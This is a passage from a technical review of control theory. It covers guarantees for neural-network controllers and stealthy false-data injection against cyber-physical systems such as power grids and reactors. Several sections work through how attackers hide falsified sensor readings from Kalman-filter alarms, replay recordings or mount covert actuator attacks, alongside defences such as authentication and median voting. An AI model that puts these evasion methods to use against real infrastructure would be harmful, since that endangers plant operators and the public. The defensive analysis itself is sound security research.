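The first of these has the lowest ordinary cost but leaves the least room for a correction. A designer may therefore prefer a stiffer baseline and let the network recover the ordinary performance. On top of k = 1, the correction c = 0.21·y restores k = 0.79 exactly, and with ρ = 3 the clip has no effect until the reading exceeds 14 degrees. The actual amplification of that loop is 1.34, but for ε = 1 the clip guarantees only a bound of 5 degrees. Training cannot improve this bound because it must hold for the worst network that the clip allows.

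For a nonlinear plant, the same argument requires a baseline loop that is input-to-state stable (ISS) with respect to sensor and actuator errors together. For linear models, H-infinity synthesis can provide the baseline, but ρ limits the correction's peak, so the bound must use the loop's peak gain rather than its H-infinity norm.

The correction can also grow with the reading. If its gain from the reading is at most g, the small-gain argument bounds the amplification by (1 + g)/(0.8 − g) for g below 0.8, and with accurate readings the reactor returns to its target. A tight Lipschitz bound on the correction alone is safe because the baseline stabilises the reactor, whereas a tight bound on the whole policy made the unstable reactor more fragile.

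### Projecting onto actions that keep a Lyapunov function falling

In *Enforcing robust control guarantees within neural network policies*, Donti, Roderick and colleagues (2020) let the network choose any action that is provably good enough in the current state. They assume a continuous-time model ẋ = A·x + B·u + G·w with known matrices and an unknown disturbance w, whose size is at most |C·x + D·u|. This kind of limit suits modelling errors, which shrink near the target. The method has three steps.

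1. Before training, a convex program finds a linear baseline and a quadratic Lyapunov function V that falls at a fixed rate under every allowed w.
2. In each state, the policy computes the set of all actions for which V still falls at that rate under every allowed w. The baseline's action always belongs to the set, so it is never empty.
3. The network proposes the baseline's action plus a correction, and the policy applies the nearest action in the set.

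If D = 0, step 3 has a closed-form solution with a single max(·, 0) unit. Training passes gradients through the projection, and the guarantee holds from the first update.

Suppose that in a discrete-time version of the reactor, the growth factor is anywhere between 1.1 and 1.3, and |x| must fall by at least 20% per step. The network can then choose any action between −7.6 and −2 at 4 degrees above target, and any action between −0.76 and −0.2 at 0.4 degrees. This range widens with distance from the target, whereas a clip allows a range of the same width everywhere.

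Donti and colleagues compared the robust linear baseline with networks trained by PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. The table gives each controller's average cost under ordinary conditions and under a disturbance that an optimiser chose, within the allowed limits, to raise that controller's cost.

| Simulated plant | Robust linear baseline | Network with projection | Network without projection |
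| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Synthetic, 5 states | 253 / 1,009 | 33 / 2,321 | 21 / unstable |
| Cart-pole | 10.2 / 42.2 | 8.4 / 16.3 | 7.2 / 172.1 |
| Quadrotor in a plane | 13.8 / 64.8 | 8.3 / 26.5 | 7.7 / 137.6 |
| Microgrid | 0.73 / 0.99 | 0.61 / 8.91 | 0.61 / unstable |

Under ordinary conditions, the projected network's cost was 16% to 87% lower than the baseline's. Under attack, it remained stable on every system tested, but its cost on the microgrid was nine times the baseline's. The theorem guarantees that V decreases, but it does not guarantee a low cost. A network trained against an adversary without projection became unstable on the synthetic plants.

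The guarantee covers disturbances of the plant but not of the sensors, because the policy computes the set of good actions from the true state. If the reactor policy used the reading instead, it would be allowed to apply u = −1.9·y. With a growth factor of 1.1, this can amplify sensor errors by a factor of 9.5, while the baseline u = −y never amplifies them by more than 1.43. To cover sensor errors, an action would have to be good in every state within ε of the reading. For a reading of 4 and ε = 1, that leaves the actions between −5.7 and −2.5. When the reading is within about 1.7 degrees of the target, no action qualifies, much as in the measurement-robust barrier filter, and the policy needs a fallback.

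### Corrections that cannot destabilise the loop

Projection rules out good policies that do not decrease the chosen V. Another construction drops V and changes the network's input.

For the reactor with k = 1, a copy of the stabilised loop can run in software as x̂(t+1) = 0.2·x̂(t) + c(t), where c(t) is the network's correction. The network receives only the gap between the sensor reading and the copy's prediction, y − x̂. The correction moves the reactor and the copy by the same amount, so it cancels out of the gap, which depends only on the sensor errors and is at most 2.25·ε. The network's output therefore never feeds back into its input. If the network's gain is q, the correction is at most 2.25·q·ε, and the clipping formula bounds the state.

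| Gain of the correction | Amplification at most, network receives y | Amplification at most, network receives y − x̂ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 5.0 | 2.7 |
| 1 | no guarantee | 4.1 |
| 2 | no guarantee | 6.9 |

*Parametrizations of All Stable Closed-loop Responses* (Galimberti, Furieri and Ferrari-Trecate, 2024) proves a general version for nonlinear plants in discrete time, with disturbances on both the sensors and the actuators. If the plant is stable, every stable map Q from the gap to the action gives a stable loop, and every controller that keeps the loop stable has this form for some Q. "Stable" here means that disturbances of finite size, for example finite energy, cause responses of finite size. A numerical bound on the amplification also requires a limit on Q's gain.

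Some recurrent networks are stable for any values of their weights, so a designer can train one as Q by ordinary gradient descent. The designer can stop training at any time, or choose any cost function, without losing stability. In Galimberti and colleagues' simulations, a simple baseline drives mobile robots to their targets, and the learned part lets them avoid obstacles and each other.

They also offer a version for plants that are unstable without a baseline controller, but its theorem still assumes that the plant's responses to two inputs differ by at most a fixed multiple of the difference between the inputs. No unstable linear plant satisfies this, because a single push to one of two identical copies makes their responses grow ever further apart. Copying the stabilised loop, as in the example, avoids the problem.

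The construction needs a good model. If the reactor's true growth factor is 1.3 and the copy assumes 1.2, up to 0.18 times the correction feeds back into the gap. Galimberti and colleagues require Q's gain to be below one divided by the gain of the model error, which here means below 5.6. When the model error is unknown, they suggest lowering Q's gain until the loop is stable, which relies on trial and error instead of a proof.

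### Changing the network while the plant runs

Saccani, Furieri and Ferrari-Trecate (2026), in *Stability-Preserving Online Adaptation of Neural Closed-loop Maps*, retrain such a network during operation. Switching is risky because a loop can become unstable by switching between two controllers that would each be stable alone. In their scheme a new network starts with an empty memory and receives the current state as its first input, so the state at the moment of the switch acts like one more disturbance. A switch may happen only if

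g·(q + 1)·|x| ≤ r,

where g is the gain of the stabilised plant, q the gain of the new network and r a budget for this switch. Otherwise the old network stays in place. On the reactor with k = 1, g is 1.25 for peaks. With a budget of 1 degree, a network with gain 1 can take over within 0.4 degrees of the target, and one with gain 3 only within 0.2 degrees.

The main theorem guarantees that the loop stays stable after any number of switches, provided the sequence of budgets is finite in the chosen measure of size. For energy, the squares of the budgets must have a finite sum. ISS follows only in a corollary, which requires switches at fixed times and budgets that shrink towards a multiple of the largest disturbance. Nobody knows that disturbance in advance. If the designer uses an assumed bound instead, the guaranteed distance from the target depends on the assumption and no longer shrinks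 when the actual disturbance is smaller.

The method assumes a known model and exact measurements of the full state, and it covers only plant disturbances. The network receives an estimate of the latest disturbance calculated from two successive readings. On the example plant, sensor errors could shift that estimate by as much as 2.2·ε. A linear loop would tolerate this error as one more bounded input, but the theorem does not cover it for nonlinear plants.

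In simulation, two vehicles passed through a narrow gap while the controller tried to update the network every two steps. Over 50 runs, the average cost was 35.1% lower than with the same kind of network trained only in advance, and 40.3% lower when two sudden pushes hit the vehicles. These figures measure the benefit of updating the network but don't compare the updated network with the linear baseline.

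### Replacing a robust predictive controller with a network

Model-predictive control (MPC) plans several actions ahead with a model, applies the first one, and plans again from the new state. Robust MPC leaves a margin before every limit so that bounded disturbances cannot push the plant past the limit. Planning at every step can take too long on small hardware.

Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026), in *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, train a network to imitate the planner and then run only the network. The difference between the network's action and the planner's takes the place of the clipped correction, but it must be proved small.

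1. Choose an allowed action error e and design the MPC to tolerate any action error up to e.
2. Compute the MPC's action at so many points that every relevant state is within a distance δ of one of them.
3. Train the network to match those actions to within e₀, while keeping its Lipschitz constant below a limit L.

If M is the Lipschitz constant of the MPC, the error between the points is at most e₀ + (M + L)·δ. Setting δ = (e − e₀)/(M + L) therefore keeps this error at or below e.

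The main test used a simulated chemical reactor with four concentrations as states and the concentration of one feed as the action. The allowed error was 0.05 mol/L, a tenth of the action's range. With e₀ = 0.01, M = 3.15 and L = 3.5, δ was 0.006, and covering the region took 6.4 million points. Halving δ would require 16 times as many points.

The network imitates the MPC, so its advantage is speed rather than better control. It needed 0.59 milliseconds per action on average, compared with 20.73 for the MPC. Over 100 runs of 160 steps, the largest action error was 0.00086, the two sets of trajectories stayed close together, and neither controller violated a limit.

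Tolerating the network's errors also narrows the range of states the planner can use. In a second test with a vertically moving drone, an allowed error of 3 newtons shrank the permitted altitude range by about 31% and the velocity range by 37% at the end of a 30-step plan.

The proof has some weaknesses. Alsmeier and colleagues estimated M from slopes at 10,000 sampled states, which can miss steeper slopes elsewhere. The MPC's action can also change abruptly where a different limit becomes active, so the nearby training point must lie in the same smooth region as the state, and dense sampling alone does not ensure this. The theorem gives feasibility and ISS with probability one because random noise almost never puts the plant exactly on an exceptional state, but an attacker who chooses the disturbance could aim for those states.

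Alsmeier and colleagues list measurement noise among the disturbances that the theorem allows, but they model every disturbance as added to the state, and the network receives the true state. By the margin argument for Lyapunov certificates, a measurement error of size ε is equivalent to a state disturbance of at most 0.05·3.5·ε = 0.175·ε, where 0.05 is the plant's sensitivity to the action. The design reserved 0.001 mol/L for disturbances other than the network's own error. If nothing else disturbs the reactor, that covers measurement errors up to about 0.006 mol/L, or 1.4% of the permitted range of each concentration.

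## Stealthy false data and classical estimator-based loops

Almost every guarantee so far assumes that a reading is wrong by at most ε, but an attacker who can rewrite a sensor's messages can exceed any such bound. Many classical loops therefore include an alarm that compares each reading with a prediction from the plant model. If the plant is unstable, false readings can still drive the state away from its intended value without setting off this alarm.

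### Estimator, feedback and alarm

The usual arrangement has three parts. A Kalman filter, the standard estimator for linear plants with random noise, predicts the state and corrects its prediction with each reading. A feedback rule computes the action from the estimate. A detector monitors the innovation, which is the reading minus the filter's prediction of it. For the example plant, with estimate x̂ and innovation i,

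i(t) = y(t) − x̂(t)

x̂(t+1) = 1.2·x̂(t) + u(t) + K·i(t), with u(t) = −0.7·x̂(t).

The Kalman filter uses the gain K that minimizes the average squared estimation error. If the random disturbances to the reactor and the random thermometer noise both have variance 1, that K is 0.79, rounded here to 0.8. The LQG controllers that lack guaranteed stability margins also have this structure.

Without an attack, the innovation fluctuates around zero with a standard deviation of 1.7 degrees. An alarm threshold of three standard deviations, 5.2 degrees, gives a false alarm about once in 370 steps, and a threshold of two standard deviations gives one about every 22 steps. Anand, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems*, list other designs, including some that average the innovation over a window of recent steps and some that add up small excesses until the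 sum crosses a threshold.

### False readings that agree with one another

The first of the two founding results concerns a static test used by power-grid operators, who estimate the state of the grid from many meters at once. In the linearised model, the readings are y = H·x + noise, where x contains the unknown voltage angles and the measurement matrix H has more rows (meters) than columns (unknowns). A least-squares fit gives the estimate x̂. The bad-data test raises an alarm if the length of y − H·x̂, the mismatch between the actual readings and those the estimate implies, exceeds a threshold.

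Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved that this test misses a whole family of false readings. Suppose an attacker adds H·c to the readings, for any vector c. The fit absorbs the addition completely, so the estimate becomes x̂ + c. The new mismatch is

(y + H·c) − H·(x̂ + c) = y − H·x̂,

which is the old one. The attacker can therefore shift the estimate by any amount, as long as the false data lie in the column space of H.

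In a small example with two unknowns, three meters measure x₁, x₂ and x₁ − x₂. Raising only the first reading by 1 can increase the length of the mismatch by up to 0.58, because the readings no longer agree. Raising the first and third readings by 1 leaves the mismatch unchanged, because a true increase of 1 in x₁ would change the readings in the same way.

The attacker needs to know H and control the right meters. With m meters and n unknowns, Liu and colleagues show that any m − n + 1 meters are enough (two in the example). In a real grid, fewer can be enough because each meter depends on only a few unknowns. In a standard test model with 300 nodes and 1,122 meters, putting a chosen error into one chosen unknown usually required controlling ten meters, though four were enough in the most vulnerable case. An attacker limited to a random 30% of the meters could find an undetectable change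 about 60% of the time in that model and about 10% of the time in a 118-node model.

### A hidden error that grows with the plant

Some attacks can evade even a detector that checks readings against a prediction from the previous step. *False data injection attacks in control systems* (Mo and Sinopoli, 2010) studies a linear plant with Gaussian noise, a Kalman filter, an LQG controller and a failure detector. It gives a necessary and sufficient condition under which an attacker who controls some of the sensors can destabilise the plant without raising the alarm.

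The example plant shows the mechanism. Let e = x − x̂ be the estimation error. The action moves the plant and the prediction equally, so it cancels out and leaves

e(t+1) = 1.2·e(t) − 0.8·i(t).

With true readings, the innovation contains e, so the correction multiplies the error by 0.4 at every step. If an attacker keeps the innovation at zero, the estimator makes no correction and the error grows by 20% per step. Since i = e + v, the false part of the reading must be v = −e, which also grows by 20% per step. The table leaves out random noise and starts with one false reading of −1.

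| Step | False part v | Reading y | Innovation | Estimate x̂ | True deviation x |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.8 | −0.8 | 0 | −0.8 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.96 | −0.4 | 0 | −0.4 | 0.56 |
| 5 | −1.66 | −0.05 | 0 | −0.05 | 1.61 |
| 10 | −4.13 | 0.00 | 0 | 0.00 | 4.13 |
| 20 | −25.6 | 0.00 | 0 | 0.00 | 25.6 |

The attack's only trace is the innovation of −1 at the start, which is well within the usual noise. A first step ten times smaller would delay the attack's effects by 13 steps. Because the loop is linear, random noise adds the same fluctuations with and without the attack, so from step 1 onwards the innovation is exactly the same as if there were no attack. Changing the type of detector therefore doesn't help. The attacker doesn't need to see the true temperature, because the model determines the whole sequence of false values.

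Monitoring the estimates is no better. *Vulnerability Analysis of Nonlinear Control Systems to Stealthy False Data Injection Attacks* (2023) shows that, for an unstable linear plant under LQG control, some attacks make the estimates converge exponentially fast to those of a loop without an attack. In the table, the estimate returns to zero while the reactor overheats.

For plants with several states, Mo and Sinopoli's condition has two main parts. The plant must have an unstable mode, a pattern of deviation that does not die out by itself, and the sensors beyond the attacker's reach must not register it. (The false readings must also be able to push the estimate along that mode.)

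### What limits the attack

If the plant is stable, the hidden error fades unless the attacker keeps driving it through the innovation. An innovation of at most 1 degree can sustain an error of at most K/(1 − a). The table uses the Kalman gain for each growth factor a, with the same noise as before.

| Growth factor a | Largest estimation error per degree of innovation |
| --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.53 |
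| 0.8 | 2.3 |
| 0.95 | 11.5 |
| 0.99 | 61 |
| 1 or more | no limit |

A plant that is stable but slow to recover therefore gets little protection from its stability.

Stability also protects less if the attacker controls the actuators as well as the sensors. In what Anand and colleagues call a covert attack, the attacker pushes the plant and subtracts the effect from the readings. In the reactor with a = 0.8, a constant push of one degree per step eventually raises the temperature by 5 degrees, and the attacker hides this by subtracting the growing rise from each reading. If the attacker has an exact model, the attack is provably undetectable.

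The most direct protection is a sensor that the attacker cannot reach. If the reactor has a second thermometer that the attacker cannot alter, the innovation on that thermometer contains the whole error e, so it grows by 20% per step and soon triggers the alarm. The designer should therefore look for unstable modes that only a few sensors measure, and protect those sensors or add others.

Jovanov and Pajic (2017), in *Relaxing Integrity Requirements for Attack-Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems*, prove that authenticating sensor readings only occasionally is enough to bound the estimation error an attacker can cause while remaining undetected. This holds even if the attacker controls all the sensors and knows which readings will be authenticated. Each authenticated reading carries a cryptographic code that the attacker cannot forge, and adding the code to every message can overload a vehicle's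 internal network. In three automotive case studies, control remained satisfactory with fewer than 10% of messages authenticated.

Suppose that every tenth reading of the reactor is authentic and that the alarm threshold is 1 degree, again without noise. At each authentic reading the innovation equals the hidden error, so an attacker who wants to avoid an alarm must bring the error below 1 degree by then. This limits the error to about 3 degrees between authentic readings. An attacker who doesn't mind an alarm at the tenth reading can first drive the error to 18.7 degrees. The guarantee is therefore most useful where the plant can survive until someone responds to the alarm.

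Attackers also need a model, though not a very accurate one. If the attacker believes that the reactor's temperature deviation grows by 15% per step instead of 20%, the false readings grow too slowly and leave an innovation of about 6% of the hidden error. The error can then reach about 80 degrees before this innovation alone crosses the 5.2-degree threshold. *A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries* (2012) cites earlier experiments on power-system control software in which attacks based on limited model knowledge stayed hidden.

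*Attack-Resilient State Estimation with Intermittent Data Authentication* (Khazraei and Pajic, 2020) studies another kind of estimator, which takes a short window of sensor readings and looks for the state that explains them with the fewest false sensors. If the honest sensors alone do not determine the state, an attacker can shift this estimate by any amount, even when the plant is stable. The estimator treats each window separately, so consecutive estimates need not agree with the plant model. A detector that also checks for this agreement makes the attack harder, but unstable plants remain vulnerable. Occasionally authenticating the sensor readings restores a bound on the estimation error here too.

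### Damage at a given level of detectability

When the damage is bounded, the bound depends on how much evidence the attacker is willing to leave. *On Kalman Filtering in the Presence of a Compromised Sensor* (Bai and Gupta, 2014) studies a one-state plant without control whose only sensor is compromised. It shows that if the plant's growth factor *a* has an absolute value of at least 1, the estimation error can become arbitrarily large without detection. For stable plants, its formulas give finite errors. With *a* = 0.8 and both noise variances equal to 1, the root-mean-square estimation error is as follows.

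| Readings the filter receives | Typical error | Detectors that miss it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Honest | 1.2 | (no attack) |
| Output of a simulated copy of the plant with its own noise | 2.0 | all |
| True readings with the sign reversed | 2.6 | all |
| Readings that hold the innovation at one standard deviation | 3.9 | those that check only its average size |

Without a sensor, the error would be 1.7, so a sensor under attack can be worse than none. The first two attacks pass every statistical test of the innovations because these have the same distribution as those of an unattacked sensor. A detector that also averages the sign of the innovation would catch the last attack.

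Bai, Pasqualetti and Gupta (2017), in *Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems*, allow the defender any detector but let the attacker change only the control actions. They measure detectability by a number s. If a detector must catch the attack with some fixed probability, its false-alarm probability can shrink no faster than about e^(−s·t) after t readings. The largest average squared estimation error, for a plant with one sensor and one actuator, is then

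P + (δ − 1)·Σ, where δ is the larger solution of δ = 2s + 1 + ln δ.

Here P is the average squared error without an attack and Σ is the variance of the innovation. For the unstable example plant, P = 1.95 and Σ = 2.95.

| s | Readings needed for a thousandfold drop in false alarms, at best | Typical estimation error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | never | 1.4 |
| 0.01 | 690 | 1.6 |
| 0.1 | 69 | 2.1 |
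| 1 | 7 | 3.5 |

If the sensor readings are not falsified, an attacker who leaves no evidence (s = 0) causes no damage, even though the plant is unstable. The innovation always contains the estimation error, so a large error produces large innovations. An attacker who can falsify the readings can cancel the error in the innovation, which removes this limit.

Anand and colleagues describe the output-to-output gain, a worst-case measure for systems without noise. It is the largest energy that a performance signal, such as a temperature deviation, can have while the energy of the signal that the detector monitors stays within a fixed limit. The H-infinity norm instead compares the damage with the size of the disturbance. The output-to-output gain can be computed by convex optimisation. It is infinite if the closed loop has an unstable zero, which means that some input pattern can grow without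 showing up in the detector's signal. For false readings on the example plant, the zero is at 1.2, the same value as the plant's unstable pole. One way to make the gain finite for every stable loop is to limit the attack's energy as well, which amounts to a disturbance bound.

These measures give the size of the possible damage but not the likelihood of an attack. In *Secure Control Systems*, Teixeira, Sou and colleagues (2015) combine the two in a risk-management approach. Anand and colleagues use the number of components an attacker must control as a rough proxy for likelihood. In a 14-node grid model, a perfectly hidden attack requires control of two to six components, depending on which generator is attacked, and the generators that require the fewest are the most likely targets.

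### Why the H-infinity and ISS bounds still hold

The attack is consistent with the classical bounds, which apply only while the reading error stays within ε. For the reactor with this estimator, the amplification is 1.87, so when the false part of the reading reaches 25.6 degrees at step 20, the bound allows a deviation of up to 48 degrees. The actual deviation is 25.6 degrees. The bound is correct at every step, but the false part eventually exceeds any ε fixed in advance. The same applies to H-infinity bounds on energy, since the energy of the false readings also grows without limit.

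The bound covers small sensor errors even when the detector misses them. A constant reading error of 1 degree produces the worst case of 1.87 degrees with an innovation of only 0.33, far too small to raise an alarm. Large errors fall outside the bound, and the detector catches them only if they are inconsistent with the model. The growing false reading is consistent with the model, so it goes undetected.

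Replacing the LQG controller with another linear controller, even one designed to minimise the H-infinity norm, would not remove this weakness, because T always equals 1 and S always equals 0 at the plant's unstable pole, as in the proof of the pole-zero bound. On the example plant, a sensor disturbance that grows by 20% per step therefore eventually shifts the true state by the full size of the disturbance, while its effect on the reading shrinks to zero.

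Neural policies have this weakness too because, as argued earlier, a controller cannot distinguish two states with the same readings. In one run, the reactor follows some path x(t) and the thermometer reads correctly. In the other, the reactor starts c degrees higher and the attacker lowers each reading by c·1.2ᵗ. The readings, and therefore the actions, are the same in both runs, so the second reactor is c·1.2ᵗ degrees above the first at every step. Any detector, learned or designed, also gives the same output in both runs.

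Anand and colleagues deal mainly with linear controllers and refer readers to a separate review for loops based on reinforcement learning. For a linear plant with an unstable mode, the two-run argument also applies to learned policies, because training against false readings cannot teach a policy to tell the two runs apart. A neural policy for the reactor would need an uncompromised second thermometer or authenticated readings, just as the Kalman filter does.

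## What a disturbance bound leaves out when the disturbance is an attacker

Worst-case guarantees are vulnerable to an attacker because they assume that disturbances are bounded. Research on attacks against control systems often begins by criticizing robust control, but the criticism can mix this assumption with a separate one about randomness. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, object that robust control treats disturbances as natural and bounded, although an attacker's disturbances are neither. *Critical Infrastructure Security Goes to Space* (2023) describes many control designs as assuming "a stochastic process with bounded noise". Readers could easily conclude from such descriptions that robust control fails against an intelligent opponent because it assumes random noise, but randomness is not the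 problem for worst-case guarantees.

### An intelligent opponent inside the set

The first section proved that, with k = 0.7, reading errors of at most one degree never move the reactor more than 1.4 degrees off target. The proof uses only the size of each error, so it also covers an attacker who knows the plant, the controller and the current temperature. Such an attacker can push the deviation as close to 1.4 degrees as desired, while random errors spread evenly between −1 and 1 produce a typical deviation of 0.47 degrees.

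LQG control assumes that disturbances are random, since it minimises an average over Gaussian noise. Evidence from random trials, such as the 150,000 simulated runs of Xie and colleagues, relies on the same assumption. H-infinity control does not need it, because its equations solve a game against an opponent.

Trodden, Maestre and Ishii (2025), in *On the Limits of Robust Control Under Adversarial Disturbances*, derive formulas for the critical size above which a bounded attack prevents any controller from keeping a linear plant within its limits. Suppose the reactor's heater can add or remove at most one degree per step, and an attacker can push the temperature by up to 0.84 degrees after the controller has chosen its action. Once the reactor is 0.84 degrees off target, the deviation grows to 1.008, the heater removes 1, and the next push takes it to 0.848. The deviation keeps increasing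 with every step, even though the controller measures the temperature exactly. If the pushes are at most 0.83 degrees, the heater can cancel the growth at each step. Above the critical size, detecting the attack doesn't help the operator. For unstable plants, Trodden and colleagues find that the critical size depends mainly on the growth rate.

### How an attacker leaves the set

Designers often take ε from the sensor's data sheet. A thermometer with a stated accuracy of half a degree gives ε = 0.5 and a bound of 0.7 degrees. But the stated accuracy describes a working thermometer, and an attacker who can rewrite its messages can send any number. Cárdenas, Amin and Sastry, in *Research Challenges for the Security of Control Systems*, model a replaced sensor as an error equal to the attacker's value minus the true value, so the size of the error depends on the state of the plant. Rejecting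 implausible readings does not restore the bound, because zero, the most ordinary reading, switches the controller off and lets the reactor run away.

A replaced sensor also causes a different kind of error from the ones ε describes. Suppose the reactor has five thermometers, and the controller uses their average. If each is wrong by at most 0.5 degrees, so is the average. If one reads 100 degrees too low and the others are accurate, the average is 20 degrees too low. Such an error is sparse, meaning it affects few sensors, but it can be any size. An ε large enough to cover it would also allow errors that large on all five thermometers at once.

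A limit on total energy fails if the attack continues. The earlier guarantee of 0.81 degrees for k = 0.7 assumed a total energy of at most 1. An attacker who makes every reading one degree too high reaches that limit with the first reading and takes the reactor to 1.05 degrees with the second. Raising the limit to cover 100 such readings loosens the guarantee to 8.1 degrees, although the true worst case is still 1.4. A limit on the peak is therefore the useful one for an attack with no known end.

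An attacker may also change something other than the sensors. If someone secretly raises the controller's stored target by 3 degrees, the reactor settles 4.2 degrees too hot, just as it would with a thermometer that reads 3 degrees too low. The thermometers are all accurate, so the sensor errors stay within ε. *Critical Infrastructure Security Goes to Space* describes tests in which evaluators installed malware on an engineering workstation and could then silently change the set-points of safety instruments. *Attacks Against Process Control Systems*, by Cárdenas, Amin and colleagues, reports that the Stuxnet worm reprogrammed industrial controllers and altered the data they returned, without the operators noticing. A proof about the original controller does not apply to the reprogrammed one. Designers can include a bounded actuator error in the set, but Fawzi and colleagues note that if attackers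 can send arbitrary commands to actuators, in general no control law can stabilise the system.

Finally, the attacker may want to damage something the guarantee does not cover. With k = 0.7, a reading error of one degree that flips sign at every step moves the temperature by only 0.47 degrees, a third of the worst case. But it makes the heater swing between +1.03 and −1.03 degrees per step, whereas a constant error requires only 0.28, so the heater wears out even though the temperature stays within its bound. Anand and colleagues give an example with seven connected water tanks, where the operator measures the first tank but cares about the sixth. An attack on the water supply moves the sixth tank's level far from its target while keeping the first tank's signal below the alarm threshold. Designers can include wear or cost among the signals that must stay small, but only if they think of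 it in advance.

### A frozen sensor, a replayed recording and a slow drift

Suppose the reactor is 0.1 degrees too warm when its thermometer gets stuck at zero. The controller stops acting, and the deviation grows by 20% per step. The reading error equals the deviation, so it stays within ε = 0.5 for eight steps and exceeds it at the ninth. The deviation passes the guaranteed limit of 0.7 degrees at step 11 and reaches more than 5 degrees at step 22. An ordinary fault can cause this without an attacker. In the estimator-based loop of the previous section, the innovation shrinks to zero, so an alarm that reacts only to large innovations does not go off. A check for unusually small fluctuations would detect the missing noise.

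A replayed recording passes that check too, because it contains real noise. In the same loop, the estimate follows

x̂(t+1) = −0.3·x̂(t) + 0.8·y(t).

If the attacker plays back old readings, any difference between the current estimate and the estimate at the time of recording shrinks to 30% of its size at every step. Within a few steps the innovations match those from the recording, so no test on them can detect the replay. The controller repeats its old actions, which correct old disturbances. With random pushes and thermometer noise of variance 1, the reactor is typically about 19 degrees away from its recorded path after ten steps. If the controller adds a small secret random number to each action, the replayed readings no longer match the current actions, because they contain the reactor's response to different random numbers.

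A slow drift shifts the innovation only slightly. If the false part of the reading grows by 0.01 degrees per step and stops at 3 degrees after 300 steps, the reactor ends up 5.6 degrees off target, with an average innovation of 1 degree. An alarm set at three standard deviations then sounds about once in 125 steps instead of once in 370, which an operator could easily miss. A detector that adds up small excesses over time would catch this drift, but even that detector would miss the previous section's attack that grows with the plant.

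### Tolerating a few sensors that are entirely false

One alternative is for the designer to allow errors of any size on at most q sensors, without knowing which ones, rather than a small error on every sensor.

Taking the median of the five thermometers instead of the average is enough to protect against this attack. Suppose two thermometers are under attack and the other three are within 0.5 degrees of the truth. At least three readings are at or below the median, and at least three are at or above it. Each group includes at least one accurate reading, so the median lies between two accurate readings and is also within 0.5 degrees of the truth. The closed-loop guarantee of 0.7 degrees therefore holds again, whether the two attacked thermometers are frozen, replayed, drifting or reporting a million degrees.

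Fawzi and colleagues generalise this to linear plants whose sensors measure different things. They assume a fixed, unknown set of attacked sensors and no noise on the others, and reconstruct the state from several successive readings. They can do this for any attack on q sensors exactly when any two different states would, without an attack, eventually give different readings on more than 2q sensors. If two states give different readings on only 2q sensors, the attacker can falsify q of them when the plant is in one state and the other q when it is in the other, making the readings identical. For example, if two of four thermometers report 4 degrees and the other two report −2, nobody can tell which pair is false.

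With p sensors, q must therefore be less than p/2, and almost all linear plants can tolerate any q below this limit. A better controller cannot raise the limit. Fawzi and colleagues prove that if some control law brings the plant to its target fast enough despite attacks on any q sensors, then the state can also be reconstructed despite those attacks.

The ideal method finds the smallest set of false sensors that explains the readings, which is NP-hard in general. Fawzi and colleagues replaced it with a convex problem that computers can solve efficiently. They tested this method on a model of a 14-node power grid with 35 sensors, one of which they protected from attack because the state cannot be determined without it. The method recovered the state in all 200 simulations for up to four attacked sensors and in over 90% for up to twelve. The attacked sensors and the false values were random,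 so an attacker who chose them to defeat the method might succeed with fewer sensors.

*Attack-Resilient H2, H-infinity, and L1 State Estimator* (Nakahira and Mo, 2018) combines sparse attacks with bounded noise on all sensors and requires only a bounded estimation error. With at most q sensors under attack, this is possible exactly when every mode that does not decay on its own can still be detected after removing any 2q sensors. A stable plant always meets this condition, because an estimator can ignore its sensors and still have a bounded error. The method runs a separate estimator for every group that leaves out q sensors, discards a group when its innovations are larger than noise alone could cause, and combines the remaining estimates. With 20 sensors and q = 5 there are 15,504 groups, so the method suits plants where few sensors can be compromised.

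When sensor readings leave several states plausible, a controller can still look for an action that is safe in all of them. *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2024) gives conditions under which this works. *Secure Safety Filter* (Tan, Sundar and colleagues, 2025) also accounts for bounded noise and tests the idea on a real drone. Its filter finds all the states that fit the readings if at most s sensors are falsified, then changes the proposed action as little as possible to keep the system safe in every such state.

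Suppose the reactor's two thermometers, one of which may be false, read 4 and −2 degrees. A true reading is off by at most 0.5 degrees, and the reactor must stay within 5 degrees of its target. Any action between −2 and −0.4 is safe whichever reading is true. But to remain plausible, the false reading must follow the plant's growth, so the gap between the readings grows from 6 degrees to 10.4 after three steps. By then no action can keep both possible states within limits. Tan and colleagues' theorem assumes that the filter always finds an action, which they describe as hard to verify in general. In their drone tests, the filter commanded zero velocity when it found none. *Secure Safety Filter Design for Sampled-data Nonlinear Systems under Sensor Spoofing Attacks* (2025) extends the approach to nonlinear plants.

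All these methods also assume a value for q. *Critical Infrastructure Security Goes to Space* points out that owners often save money by buying identical devices for redundancy. An attacker who finds a weakness in one can compromise them all. Five identical thermometers on one network may protect against a broken instrument but not against someone who can rewrite that network's messages.

### Taking the set from the alarm threshold

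Another reply is to derive the set from the alarm. An attacker who wants to avoid an alarm must keep the innovation below the threshold, which limits the false readings regardless of the data sheet. Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *On Reachable Sets of Hidden CPS Sensor Attacks*, study a less restricted attacker, who knows the plant, the estimator and the detector and triggers alarms exactly as often as false alarms normally occur. This attacker can make the innovation any size when an alarm is raised, so the paper restricts the innovations and the random disturbances to ranges, each chosen to hold with a set probability, and bounds the estimation errors that can result. As in the previous section, there is no finite bound for unstable plants.

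For the stable reactor with a = 0.8 and an attacker who triggers no alarm, the estimator's gain K and the threshold determine the bound. The table uses the same noise as before and the feedback gain k = 0.46, which gives the best ordinary performance. The last column shows the attacker's contribution without the random fluctuations.

| Estimator gain K | Threshold | False alarm, once in | Typical estimation error, no attack | Largest hidden deviation of the reactor |
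| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.46 (Kalman) | 4.6 degrees | 370 steps | 1.17 | 7.4 |
| 0.46 (Kalman) | 3.1 degrees | 22 steps | 1.17 | 5.0 |
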